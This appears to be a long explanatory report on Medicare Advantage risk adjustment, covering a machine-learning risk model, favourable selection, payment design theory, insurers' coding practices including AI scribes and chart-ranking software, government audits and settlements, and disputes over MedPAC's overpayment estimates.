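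They defend R-squared of log cost as a measure of the financial risk to a plan. If costs are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, a higher value means that a plan needs fewer members before its payments settle close to its costs, which would help small plans most. But the argument depends heavily on that assumption. A plan's total gain or loss is the sum of its errors in dollars, and if members join at random, the variance of that sum is proportional to the average squared error. Franklin reduced the average squared error by only about 1 per cent, so a small plan's finances would be hardly any steadier.

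The result for the spread of costs among people with similar scores is more persuasive, because insurers can use that spread to pick low-cost members. In the lowest tenth of predicted risk, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of actual cost was $1,881 under CMS's formula and $437 under Franklin. In the highest tenth, the gaps were $22,131 and $21,721 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

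### Lower scores for Black and Hispanic members

Franklin's accuracy has an awkward consequence for groups that have had less access to care. The table shows what percentage of each group falls in the tenth of the whole population with the lowest costs.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by CMS's formula | 10.1% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Predicted by Franklin | 15.8% | 22.9% | 8.8% |
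| Actual cost | 16.0% | 23.1% | 8.8% |

Franklin comes very close to the actual figures. Its R-squared for log cost is highest for Hispanic members, at 0.55, against 0.48 for Black members and 0.42 for White members.

Reitsma and colleagues found a surplus in payments for Black and Hispanic members under the older formula. A more accurate model would tend to remove that surplus, even though low spending can reflect unmet need. Shenfeld and colleagues say that simply replacing the formula with a machine-learning model may not bring the desired changes in payment or care.

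### The size of favourable selection

The main financial argument for accuracy is that it should reduce favourable selection. MedPAC estimates that selection will raise payments to Medicare Advantage insurers in 2026 by about 11 per cent, or $57 billion, over what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. Coding intensity adds a further $22 billion. Without either effect, Medicare Advantage would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare, so MedPAC puts the net excess at $76 billion.

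MedPAC defines selection as how much less a plan's members would have cost in traditional Medicare than their risk scores predict, which excludes savings that insurers make by managing care. MedPAC lists several causes, including health differences that the scores miss and plan benefits that appeal less to people whose costs the scores underpredict. It considers its overall estimate reasonably robust. The USC Schaeffer Center describes an industry campaign to discredit MedPAC's findings on overpayment.

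Selection has also lasted through changes in the formula. KFF reports that MedPAC's estimates of it have stayed between 9 and 11 per cent.

Insurers have to accept everyone who applies, but they don't need to know which applicants will be profitable. As van de Ven and van Kleef explain, a plan's design can lead people to sort themselves by what they know about their own health. The survey data Brown and colleagues used are consistent with this. Only people who reported excellent health rated private Medicare plans above traditional Medicare, and among the private plans' members, the sickest were the most likely to switch back.

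Shenfeld and colleagues simulated how much Franklin might save, assuming that people are more likely to join Medicare Advantage the further their predicted cost ranks above their actual cost. With the weakest selection they tried, someone in the top tenth of predicted cost and the bottom tenth of actual cost has a 52 per cent chance of joining, compared with 50 per cent for the average person. With the strongest, the chance is 61 per cent.

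Replacing CMS's formula with Franklin cut the overpayment from $110 to $87 per member per year in the weakest case, and from $510 to $427 in the strongest. The second reduction is $83, or 16 per cent, but the paper gives it as $99. The paper's upper estimate of savings, $3.25 billion a year, is $99 multiplied by 32.8 million members, and Penn LDI repeats that estimate. The correct reduction of $83 gives about $2.7 billion. The lower estimate, $750 million, is unaffected.

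Even $510 is less than half of the $1,158 per member that the paper derives from MedPAC's estimate for 2024. Shenfeld and colleagues call the simulation "at best suggestive". The simulation also uses the same rule for who joins under both formulas, whereas real insurers would find out whom the new formula overpays for and adjust their plans to attract them.

### How a better formula can raise overpayment

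Medicare's risk formula has already had a much larger gain in accuracy. The HCC formula that CMS began to phase in from 2004 explained 11 per cent of the variation in costs, compared with about 1 per cent for the formula based on age and sex. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that overpayments fell after the change.

Their explanation starts from the fact that costs vary more among sick people than among healthy ones. A simple example adapted from their paper has three equally common kinds of people. An insurer can attract healthy people for $1,000 each through advertising or extra benefits. Attracting only one kind of cancer patient is harder, so it costs $2,000 each.

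| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer, having chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Flat payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Profit with flat payment | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Risk-adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Profit with risk adjustment | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

With a flat payment, insurers enrol healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. The risk-adjusted formula pays the average cost of each diagnosis group. This raises R-squared from 0 to 0.36, and the predictive ratio is exactly 1 for people with cancer and for people without it. But insurers now enrol patients in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5 for each.

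Insurers' profit falls from 2 to 1.5 because they spend more to find the right patients. If they had kept the same members, the new formula would have eliminated the overpayment.

The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment falls from 3 to 2.5. Theory alone therefore cannot show whether a more accurate formula saves money.

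Brown and colleagues used a survey of about 11,000 people a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their Medicare records, to compare people who moved from traditional Medicare into a private plan with people who stayed. Before 2004, those who moved had cost $2,847 less in the year before moving than those who stayed. This difference barely changed after 2004, but the movers' risk scores rose enough to close about a third of the gap in scores between the two groups. Relative to their scores, people joining private plans now cost over $1,200 less than those who had joined before 2004.

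Brown and colleagues also looked at which people the new formula overpaid for. Hispanic members cost about $1,200 less than the plans were paid for them before the change, and those with congestive heart failure cost about $3,500 less after it. The formula also put breast and prostate cancer in the same category, although breast cancer is about $1,900 a year cheaper to treat. After the change, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS from 2001 to 2003, later said that insurers now wanted to find a $50,000 patient, because nobody can make an $8,000 margin on an $8,000 payment.

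Private plans did not have to report their members' costs, so Brown and colleagues used deaths as a substitute. Members of private plans were less likely to die than their risk scores implied, and this gap was larger after the change. They converted the difference into an extra overpayment of $317 per member per year. CMS also raised payments generally in those years to soften the change for insurers. With these increases included, the figure is between $736 and $988.

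These estimates are uncertain, and later evidence is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite a study by McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse that found less selection in 2007 and 2008, but MedPAC found about as much as before. If selection did fall, one possible reason is that by 2007 CMS was paying plans 13 to 14 per cent more than traditional Medicare's costs, even for an average mix of members. At that rate, an insurer can profit by accepting everyone and avoiding the cost of selection.

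The 2004 reform made sick members profitable for the first time. CMS already pays extra for them under its current formula, so switching to Franklin would be a smaller change. But if insurers did respond by seeking members who cost less than their scores predict, they would have the most opportunity among people with high scores, where Franklin leaves the spread of costs almost unchanged.

Patients seem to have gained little from the earlier reform. It made the formula about ten times better at explaining costs, but Brown and colleagues found little or no improvement in several measures of members' satisfaction and quality of care.

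### Setting payments by their incentives

If insurers respond to payments, the most accurate prediction may not be the best payment. Jacob Glazer and Thomas McGuire developed this argument in *Optimal Risk Adjustment in Markets with Adverse Selection* (2000). In Brown and colleagues' summary, a regulator should choose the formula's weights for the incentives they create, and using a predictive model is a fundamental mistake.

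Suppose half of all people cost $10,000 a year and half cost $2,000. CMS cannot observe which group a person is in, but it has a signal, such as a diagnosis code, that is right 75 per cent of the time. Of the people with a high-cost signal, three quarters cost $10,000 and one quarter cost $2,000, so their average cost is $8,000. The average for people with a low-cost signal is $4,000. A regression would set payments at these two amounts.

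Three quarters of people who really are expensive have the right signal, so an insurer receives on average

0.75 × $8,000 + 0.25 × $4,000 = $7,000

for each of them, and loses $3,000. It receives an average of $5,000 for each cheap person and gains $3,000. The predictions are correct on average for each signal, but an insurer with an excellent heart clinic would still lose money by attracting people who need it.

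To remove this incentive, the average payment for each kind of person has to equal that person's cost. If H is the payment for a high signal and L the payment for a low one,

0.75H + 0.25L = $10,000

0.25H + 0.75L = $2,000

The solution is H = $14,000 and L = −$2,000, so the insurer pays CMS $2,000 for each person with a low signal. In general, Glazer and McGuire's solution for an imperfect signal is a linear transformation. Here it keeps the average payment at $6,000 and quadruples the difference between the two payments.

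These payments are terrible predictions. Their mean absolute error is $6,000, compared with $3,000 for the regression, and their R-squared is −2, compared with 0.25 for the regression and 0 for paying the same amount for everyone. But unlike the regression, they remove the reason to avoid sick people.

This works only if insurers attract people by their true health and cannot choose them by their signal. An insurer that could pick people with a high signal would receive $14,000 each for members who cost $8,000 on average. Another problem is that the reward for turning a low signal into a high one, perhaps by adding a code, rises from $4,000 to $16,000. This is a serious drawback for Medicare because the insurers supply the diagnoses.

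A more accurate signal makes the problem smaller. If the signal were right 90 per cent of the time, the regression would set the payments $6,400 apart, and removing the selection incentive would require a difference of $10,000 instead of $16,000. Accuracy therefore helps even a regulator who does not want to use predictions directly as payments.

Later work looks for a compromise. Among the weights that give plans a reason to provide efficient quality, Glazer and McGuire (2002) choose those that explain the most predictable cost. Glazer, McGuire and Shi (2018), in *Risk Adjustment of Health Plan Payments to Correct Inefficient Plan Choice*, look for weights that lead people to choose suitable plans. They use constrained regression, which Reitsma and colleagues applied to racial gaps. Van de Ven and van Kleef agree that a regulator may reasonably prefer a formula with a lower R-squared if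 it protects chronically ill people better. They still recommend ordinary regression for estimating costs, because it has good statistical properties and works directly with monetary amounts.

### Accuracy and the incentive to control costs

Refunding whatever each insurer spends would match payments to costs perfectly, but insurers would then have no reason to avoid waste. *Tradeoffs in the Design of Health Plan Payment Systems* (Geruso and McGuire, 2014) measures this trade-off with two quantities. Fit is the R-squared of the whole payment system, and power is the share of an extra dollar of care that the insurer bears. A flat payment has a fit of 0 and a power of 1, while a full refund has a fit of 1 and a power of 0.

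Between these extremes, the government could pay a fraction *r* of the average cost plus a fraction 1 − *r* of each member's actual cost. The power is then *r*. Each error is *r* times what it would be with a flat payment, so squaring gives

fit = 1 − *r*² = 1 − power²

Adding a refund of 10 per cent of actual costs to a flat rate raises R-squared from 0 to 0.19. CMS could therefore match Franklin's R-squared of 0.121 without using any diagnoses, by paying a flat rate and refunding about 6 per cent of each member's costs. If it kept its existing formula, it would need to refund only about 0.6 per cent. That would reduce each predictable profit or loss by just 0.6 per cent, which would hardly change an insurer's behaviour. An increase in R-squared from 0.110 to 0.121 is not, by itself, evidence that insurers have much less reason to select.

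Risk adjustment also weakens the incentive to control costs, because the visits that produce diagnoses also cost money. Geruso and McGuire estimated the effect with insurance claims from two million working-age adults. They deleted 10 per cent of hospital stays or outpatient visits at random, along with the diagnoses recorded there, and recalculated costs and payments.

| | Fit | Power for hospital care | Power for outpatient care |
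|---|---|---|---|
| Formula using the previous year's diagnoses | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Formula using the same year's diagnoses | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

When payment is based on same-year diagnoses, an insurer that avoids a dollar of hospital care loses 38 cents of payment. Across the ten largest clinical areas, an insurer would recover anywhere from 9 to 80 cents of each extra dollar of hospital care, which gives it a reason to be generous in some areas and sparing in others.

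Medicare and Franklin both use the previous year's diagnoses, so both should keep most of the incentive to control costs. But Shenfeld told Penn LDI that more accurate payments come with a weaker incentive for efficient care. The risk of weakening that incentive would be greater if CMS added data on prescriptions and past use of care to improve predictions for expensive members. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest such data as a possible extension, but warn against rewarding insurers for overprescribing.

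Fit does not reliably show how strong an insurer's incentive is to select enrollees. Van de Ven and van Kleef compare refunding 50 per cent of insurers' costs with the Dutch payment formula of 2016. The refund has a fit of 0.75 but reduces predictable profits and losses for important groups by only half, while the formula reduces them by 84 per cent with a fit of 0.298. This is because much of the refund covers costs that nobody could have predicted, whereas the formula concentrates on differences that an insurer could use to select enrollees.

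### Where accuracy does help

For the same reason, a small gain in R-squared can be worth having. When researchers added socio-economic characteristics to a Dutch formula, its R-squared rose only from 0.3438 to 0.3440. But the change removed the average profit or loss on each socio-economic group, so insurers no longer had that reason to prefer one group to another.

Franklin's best case is of this kind. CMS's formula overpredicts costs by nearly $1,200 a year for people without a paying condition, or about $14.5 billion across the 12 million of them in the group that Shenfeld and colleagues studied. Insurers can benefit from such a large, simple error without sophisticated data. Franklin can distinguish among these people using codes that CMS already collects. It could also reduce overpayment for current members before insurers had time to respond. Brown and colleagues estimate that the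 2004 reform cut overpayment by about $700 for people who were already in private plans, but that overpayment rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for those who joined later.

Accurate payment can also help patients indirectly. CMS's formula underpredicts costs for people who are frail or have seven or more paying conditions, and correcting that error would make good care for them less of a financial liability for insurers. Franklin's modest results for expensive members suggest that it would make less difference for these people than for low-cost members. The subgroup results that Shenfeld and colleagues emphasise are rank correlations and R-squared of log cost, neither of which measures how many dollars an insurer would still gain or lose on a frail member.

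## How insurers and their software raise recorded risk

An insurer can profit by attracting members who cost less than their scores predict or by raising the scores of the members it already has. MedPAC estimates that coding made Medicare Advantage members' scores about 17 per cent higher in 2023 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Chart reviews and health risk assessments accounted for about half of that difference. The rest came from other methods, such as paying doctors to record diagnoses.

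CMS's formula uses only one year's diagnoses, so insurers have to collect every diagnosis again each year. If a doctor treats Mr Smith's heart failure in 2025 but nobody codes it that year, his insurer gets nothing for it in 2026. Insurers therefore use old claims, earlier risk scores and prescriptions to identify members who probably have a condition that nobody has coded yet. An insulin prescription, for example, probably means the member has diabetes.

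### Searching old records

Some of the gaps that a chart review fills have innocent causes. A doctor may have left a diagnosis off the claim, the insurer may not have sent CMS a record of the visit, or the form may not have had room for every diagnosis from the visit.

The insurer pays for the chart review and receives any extra payment that results. MedPAC notes that some insurers and their contractors appear to use AI to choose the charts most likely to raise revenue. Such software would rank charts by expected revenue gain.

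Suppose Mr Smith's prescriptions and past claims suggest a 15 per cent chance that he has morbid obesity that nobody has recorded. If a review costs $30, the expected gain is 15 per cent of $1,968, minus the $30, or about $265.

This ranking gives no credit for finding unsupported codes. Suppose a contractor reviews 1,000 charts at $30 each, and the charts contain 60 missing codes and 60 unsupported ones, each worth $2,000 a year. If the contractor only adds the missing codes, the insurer gains $120,000, or $90,000 after paying for the review. If the contractor also removes the unsupported codes, Medicare's payment stays the same and the insurer loses the $30,000 it spent. The second review produces more accurate records, but the insurer has no commercial reason to pay for it.

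The main financial reason to remove wrong codes is to avoid a penalty. If an audit finds no support for a diagnosis in the medical record, the insurer must return the money it received for that diagnosis. But for payment years up to 2017, CMS audited only about 5 per cent of contracts a year. It sampled 201 members from each, and for those years it can recover money only for the people in the sample. In a contract with 50,000 eligible members, each member had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sampled, so the expected repayment on a wrong code worth $2,000 was about 40 cents. CMS has since tried to widen its audits, and an insurer that knowingly submits false codes also risks a fraud case.

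Several lawsuits allege that insurers use chart reviews to find new codes but not to check those they have already submitted. Some also allege that an insurer knew its diagnoses lacked support. MedPAC cites cases against UnitedHealth and Anthem, among others.

KFF finds that chart reviews add diagnoses that appear in no record of a doctor's visit, and that this raises the payment for one in six Medicare Advantage members. In 2022, a third of the added diagnoses came from reviews that insurers had not linked to any visit. CMS will stop counting these unlinked diagnoses in 2027, but the linked ones will still count.

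### Questionnaires and home visits

Members usually complete a health risk assessment at a yearly check-up or during a home visit arranged by the insurer. KFF reports that insurers often reward members for taking part. The assessment can help a doctor plan care, but it can also produce a diagnosis code that raises what Medicare pays the insurer. MedPAC warns that some of these codes are based on what members report about themselves and may be inaccurate or describe conditions that are no longer active.

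MedPAC went through the 2022 records to find paying conditions whose only source was a chart review or a health risk assessment.

| | Chart reviews | Health risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one HCC identified | 12.0 million | 7.7 million |
| HCCs identified | 33.2 million | 17.1 million |
| HCCs with no other source that year | 9.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Members with at least one such HCC | 5.8 million | 3.5 million |
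| Payments from these HCCs in 2023 | $24 billion | $15 billion |

Each of these conditions brought an insurer more than $2,600 on average. MedPAC puts the combined payments at $34 billion, which is less than the sum of the two figures, presumably because both include some of the same diagnoses. Check-ups produced about 80 per cent of the payments from health risk assessments, and home visits the rest.

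If a condition appears only on a health risk assessment, no doctor or hospital treated it that year, though the diagnosis may still be correct. UnitedHealth says an external audit found that medical records supported almost 97 per cent of the diagnoses from HouseCalls, its home visit programme (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). That result counters the accusation that the visits generate false diagnoses, but it does not address the complaint that Medicare pays for conditions that nobody is treating.

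The insurer pays for the home visit, and it gains from every supported diagnosis that nobody else has recorded. If a nurse finds that a member has recovered from a condition, the insurer may lose next year's payment for it.

### Prompts and payments to doctors

Insurers also encourage doctors to record more diagnoses at ordinary visits. In what MedPAC calls pay-for-coding programmes, an insurer sends the doctor a form listing diagnoses the patient may have, based on the insurer's data. The doctor confirms the ones that apply and includes them on later claims. Some insurers pay per completed form, and others pay per diagnosis code. Doctors lose money by rejecting a wrong suggestion only when they are paid per code.

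Some insurers also own physician practices. MedPAC cites a report that one company uses a dashboard to compare the chronic conditions its physician groups have identified, and offers bonuses as an incentive.

Under many contracts, a medical group receives a percentage of the insurer's revenue for each patient, so even an independent group gains along with the insurer from an extra diagnosis. MedPAC describes a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues on primary care doctors who joined large corporate practices, which often have such contracts. Their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores rose by 25 per cent within two years and 35 per cent within five. The patients did not use more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise, so worse health is unlikely to explain the increase. But MedPAC also notes that these contracts can encourage doctors to coordinate care and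 avoid wasteful treatment.

Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that hospitals too have long used electronic record systems that remind doctors to add diagnoses for risk adjustment.

### AI tools that write the notes

An AI scribe listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor is supposed to correct before signing. The share of clinicians using AI tools for documentation or coding rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026, according to American Medical Association surveys cited in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, from the US government's audit office (GAO).

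Companies first sold scribes as a way to save doctors time and reduce burnout, but Dai and colleagues describe a shift towards selling them as a source of revenue. Ambience Healthcare advertised in 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Doximity now gives doctors a basic scribe for free, so its competitors need to offer more than a transcript. By March 2025, many scribes were moving into HCC coding, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025).

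Hospitals and medical practices usually pay for AI scribes. In traditional Medicare, they can recover the cost by billing for more complex visits. In Medicare Advantage, extra diagnoses raise the insurer's income, and doctors benefit only if their contracts give them a share. The results in Dai and colleagues' brief don't include the number of wrong diagnoses that scribes removed.

Two of those results concern diagnoses. Abridge reported that Riverside Health, in Virginia, recorded 14 per cent more HCC diagnoses per visit with its scribe. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Neither figure shows whether the extra diagnoses were correct. Nor does the Riverside figure mean that risk scores rose by 14 per cent, because a condition raises the yearly payment only once, however many visits it is recorded at.

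A larger and better-designed study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), measured billing for 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these doctors, 698 adopted a scribe. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change over the same period among doctors who had not adopted one. Before adoption, the two groups' billing had followed similar trends.

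The outcome was the relative value unit, or RVU, which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. Doctors who adopted the scribes billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit and 1.81 more per week. The weekly increase is worth $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's 2025 prices, and some of it came from about 0.8 extra visits a week. Insurers did not deny a larger share of the claims. The study covers one health system, and doctors chose whether to adopt, so the difference may not be due entirely to the scribes. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the increase reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

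At the same prices, 0.04 RVUs is about $1.30 per visit. The morbid obesity code in Mr Smith's case was worth $1,968 a year to his insurer. If a scribe added one such code in every 1,500 visits, the insurer would gain about as much as the doctors did from higher billing on all 1,500. A study could therefore find a small effect on doctors' billing even if the effect on Medicare Advantage payments were large.

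Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* looks at six hospitals and health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting an AI scribe. One of the study's researchers says in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that coding intensity rose at all six. But hospitals that buy a scribe may also be trying to increase their billing in other ways.

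The evidence is still limited. Axios reports that insurers and healthcare providers in a Peterson working group agree that coding intensity has risen, especially in 2025, but that good data for that year are not yet available. None of the four studies described here measures how scribes affect members' risk scores over a full year.

An AI scribe could also raise scores by making a note sound too certain. Outpatient coding rules do not allow a code for a diagnosis that is only probable or suspected. If a doctor says a patient might have heart failure and the draft leaves out "might", the note appears to support a code that raises the insurer's payment. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with the notes doctors signed. According to HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), a post on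 a medical coding blog, the comparison covered 62,811 pairs of note sections. Doctors added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This suggests that drafts tend to overstate certainty. It also shows that doctors correct some of these errors, but not how many they miss.

### What auditors have found

In September 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published audits of two Medicare Advantage plans, HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. The auditors found that the plans had often exaggerated how ill their members were and received almost $180 million too much for 2020 and 2021, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*. Chastain (2026), in *HHS OIG*, puts HumanaChoice's share at $131 million. UnitedHealthcare's share was at least $46.9 million, according to Cathell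 (2026), in *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*.

A typical error found in such audits is an old stroke coded as a current one. The patient did have a stroke, perhaps years ago, and a doctor may have copied it from an old problem list. A current stroke raises the risk score but a past one does not, so Medicare pays the insurer for an emergency that did not happen that year. Auditors can establish that the record does not support the code without showing that anyone meant to deceive Medicare.

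Earlier CMS audits also found many errors. In the audits of 2007 data, most contracts had overpayment rates well above 10 per cent, but CMS recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts. Kaiser Health News later obtained summaries of 90 audits completed between 2011 and 2013. Of these, 71 found net overpayments, and 23 found overpayments of at least $1,000 per member.

MedPAC warns that these overpayments differ from the cost of coding intensity. When an insurer correctly records a disease that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left out, this adds to coding intensity, but an auditor will find nothing wrong. An auditor will count an old stroke recorded as current as an overpayment, but if doctors in both programmes are equally likely to make that error, it doesn't add to coding intensity. Nobody knows how much the two overlap, so it doesn't make sense to add them together or use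 one as an estimate of the other.

### Settlements with medical companies

In August 2026, the US Justice Department announced three settlements over Medicare Advantage coding. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the accusations are true.

The largest settlement was with The Villages Health, which runs medical practices in central Florida and agreed to pay $542 million. The Justice Department said the company had fabricated diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*. Humana bought the company in 2025, after that period.

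Complete Health, a primary care company, agreed to pay $14.1 million to settle a whistleblower lawsuit accusing it of submitting false diagnosis codes (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Complete Health to pay $14M to settle Medicare Advantage fraud allegations*). Monogram Health, an in-home care provider, agreed to pay $2.4 million over allegations that it inflated codes under its contracts with Cigna and Humana (Mukherjee, 2026, *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations*).

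None of these companies is an insurer. When a contract gives a medical company a share of the insurer's income, the company has its own reason to inflate diagnoses, even if the insurer has not asked it to.

### Estimating the size of coding intensity

Coding intensity is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same person would have been coded in the other programme in the same year. Comparing average scores is not enough, because one programme's members may really be sicker.

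MedPAC assumes that groups with the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in or outside an institution are equally ill on average, and attributes any remaining difference in their scores to coding. This method underestimates coding intensity if people who join Medicare Advantage are healthier than others of the same age and sex, and overestimates it if they are sicker. When MedPAC tested adding other characteristics, the overall estimate hardly changed.

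Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton avoided this assumption in *Upcoding* (2020) by looking at whole counties. When people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, their county's population gets no sicker, whichever people move, so its average score would stay the same if both programmes coded the same way. Suppose a county has 1,000 people in Medicare with an average score of 1.0, and 100 of them, also averaging 1.0, join a private plan that codes 6 per cent more intensively. The county's average rises to 1.006. Researchers can compare such changes across counties to estimate how much of a difference in scores comes from coding.

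According to MedPAC's summary, Geruso and Layton found that risk scores grew about 6 per cent faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined a private plan and about 2 per cent faster in the second, or about 8 per cent in total. Their method assumes that a county's health does not happen to change at the same time as its private enrolment.

Estimates for later years are higher. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) covers 697 contracts from 193 insurers. The average risk score in 2021 was 1.26 in Medicare Advantage and 1.07 in a comparable group in traditional Medicare. The difference of 0.19, or about 18 per cent, brought insurers an estimated $33 billion in extra payments that year. Differences in demographics or health between the two groups may have affected the result, according to the study.

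Coding intensity varied widely among insurers. UnitedHealth's average score was 0.28 higher than it would have been with traditional Medicare's coding, while Kaiser Permanente coded only slightly more intensively than traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth received 42 per cent of the extra money but, according to MedPAC, had only 27 per cent of members in 2021. Kaiser's result suggests that an insurer can operate in Medicare Advantage without coding much more intensively than traditional Medicare.

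An insurer that codes fewer diagnoses has a harder time attracting members. MedPAC illustrates this with three invented plans that cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month each.

| | Quality rating | Risk score | Monthly rebate for extra benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3.5 stars | 0.97 | $15 |
| Plan B, which codes more | 3.5 stars | 1.03 | $52 |
| Plan Z, which has better quality | 5 stars | 0.97 | $49 |

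Plan B can offer more generous benefits than Plan Z, even though its care is no cheaper and its quality rating is lower. In 2024 the differences between insurers were much larger than the six points in this example. Among the ten largest insurers, coding ranged from about 8 per cent below traditional Medicare's level to about 20 per cent above it.

### Why some sources say $28 billion and others $22 billion

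MedPAC estimates the cost of coding intensity in 2026 at $22 billion. KFF's briefing gives $28 billion for that year, but MedPAC's report lists that figure for 2025. Only the lower figure fits MedPAC's $76 billion total for 2026, because with $28 billion for coding the parts would add up to $82 billion.

MedPAC expects coding intensity to fall from 12 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026. The main reason is that CMS finished phasing in V28, which removed or limited several conditions that insurers had coded much more often than traditional Medicare. CMS also cuts scores by 5.9 per cent, so a score that was 10 per cent too high ends up about 4 per cent too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04).

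Both figures are projections, because MedPAC has risk scores only up to 2024. In March 2025 it projected coding intensity of 16 per cent for 2025. A year later it reduced this to 12 per cent, because scores under V28 were lower than expected and coding had grown more slowly. On total payments of $537 billion, a revision of that size amounts to nearly $20 billion, almost as much as the whole estimate for 2026.

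Longer projections are even less certain. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *New Data Suggests MA Overpayments of $1.2 Trillion Over the Next Decade* uses MedPAC's analysis to estimate that coding intensity will add $470 billion to federal deficits between 2026 and 2035. That averages $47 billion a year, more than twice MedPAC's figure for 2026, so the projection depends on the cost growing considerably.

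### Does traditional Medicare record too little?

Insurers argue that the difference arises because their codes are more complete and traditional Medicare under-records disease. MedPAC accepts that this partly explains it. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a Trilliant researcher makes a similar point about AI scribes, suggesting that doctors used to under-code visits, perhaps partly because they feared breaking fraud laws.

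Laboratory results offer a partial check on recorded diagnoses. MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues that used medical records and laboratory data to measure how common several conditions really were. After adjustment for age and sex, diabetes was more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Another study found that Medicare Advantage insurers reported obesity 96 per cent more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56 per cent more often.

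These results make it unlikely that Medicare Advantage members are simply sicker. The results do not show which programme's codes are more accurate, because the gap could come from under-recording in one, over-recording in the other, or both.

The insurers' argument is a good defence against the charge of cheating, but it does not remove the overpayment. As in the earlier example of 100 people, Medicare can pay twice for the same costs even when every code is correct. Even a correct diagnosis can count as upcoding under a definition from the research organisation RAND, quoted in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025). RAND defines upcoding as coding a patient as more complex than they would be coded if payment did not depend on complexity.

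### The dispute over MedPAC's method

The industry also disputes the size of the estimates. A memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts coding intensity at 1.5 to 2 per cent, compared with MedPAC's 4 per cent (Buck 2026, *MedPAC*). Both figures are what remains after the 5.9 per cent reduction.

KFF explains that the two figures describe different years. The CMS figure is for 2022, calculated as if V28 had already been in full use, while MedPAC's estimate is for 2026. Coding intensity tends to grow each year. At MedPAC's latest measured rate of 0.7 percentage points a year, four years of growth would add 2.8 points to the CMS figure, for a total of 4.3 to 4.8 per cent, slightly above MedPAC's estimate. The calculation is rough, because the growth rate comes from a single year under the previous formula, but it shows that the CMS analysis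 does not contradict MedPAC's.

The Better Medicare Alliance (2026) makes a broader objection, arguing that MedPAC's comparison is unfair because it sets two very different models of care against each other and leaves out the benefits that Medicare Advantage provides. Those extra benefits have value to members, which matters when judging whether the extra money is well spent, but leaving them out does not make the payment estimate wrong. The USC Schaeffer Center describes the estimate as how much more Medicare pays private plans than it would pay if their members were in traditional Medicare.

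In September 2026, MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended the commission's estimates of Medicare Advantage overpayments at an event held by the Better Medicare Alliance (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

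## Whether higher recorded risk brings better care

Paying more for recorded illness could still be good value if insurers that record more illness also treat more of it. That depends partly on whether coding takes effort away from care or makes care easier to give. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The teachers may drill basic skills and spend less time on creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

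### Two tasks, one of them measured

For an insurer, or a medical group that shares its revenue, the measured task is coding. Let *a* be its effort on care and *b* its effort on coding. Suppose it gains 1 from each unit of care, through professional pride, reputation or lower hospital bills, and *w* from each unit of coding. The cost of its effort is

½(a² + b²) + 0.5ab

The last term makes the tasks compete. A doctor who spends more of a visit on coding finds it harder to fit in more care. The insurer does best by raising each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

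a + 0.5b = 1

b + 0.5a = w

The solution is a = (4 − 2w)/3 for care and b = (4w − 2)/3 for coding, where w is the payment for coding. As w rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5, coding rises from 0 to 0.67 to 1.33, and care falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.33. Care falls even though its reward stays the same, because coding has become a better use of the same time.

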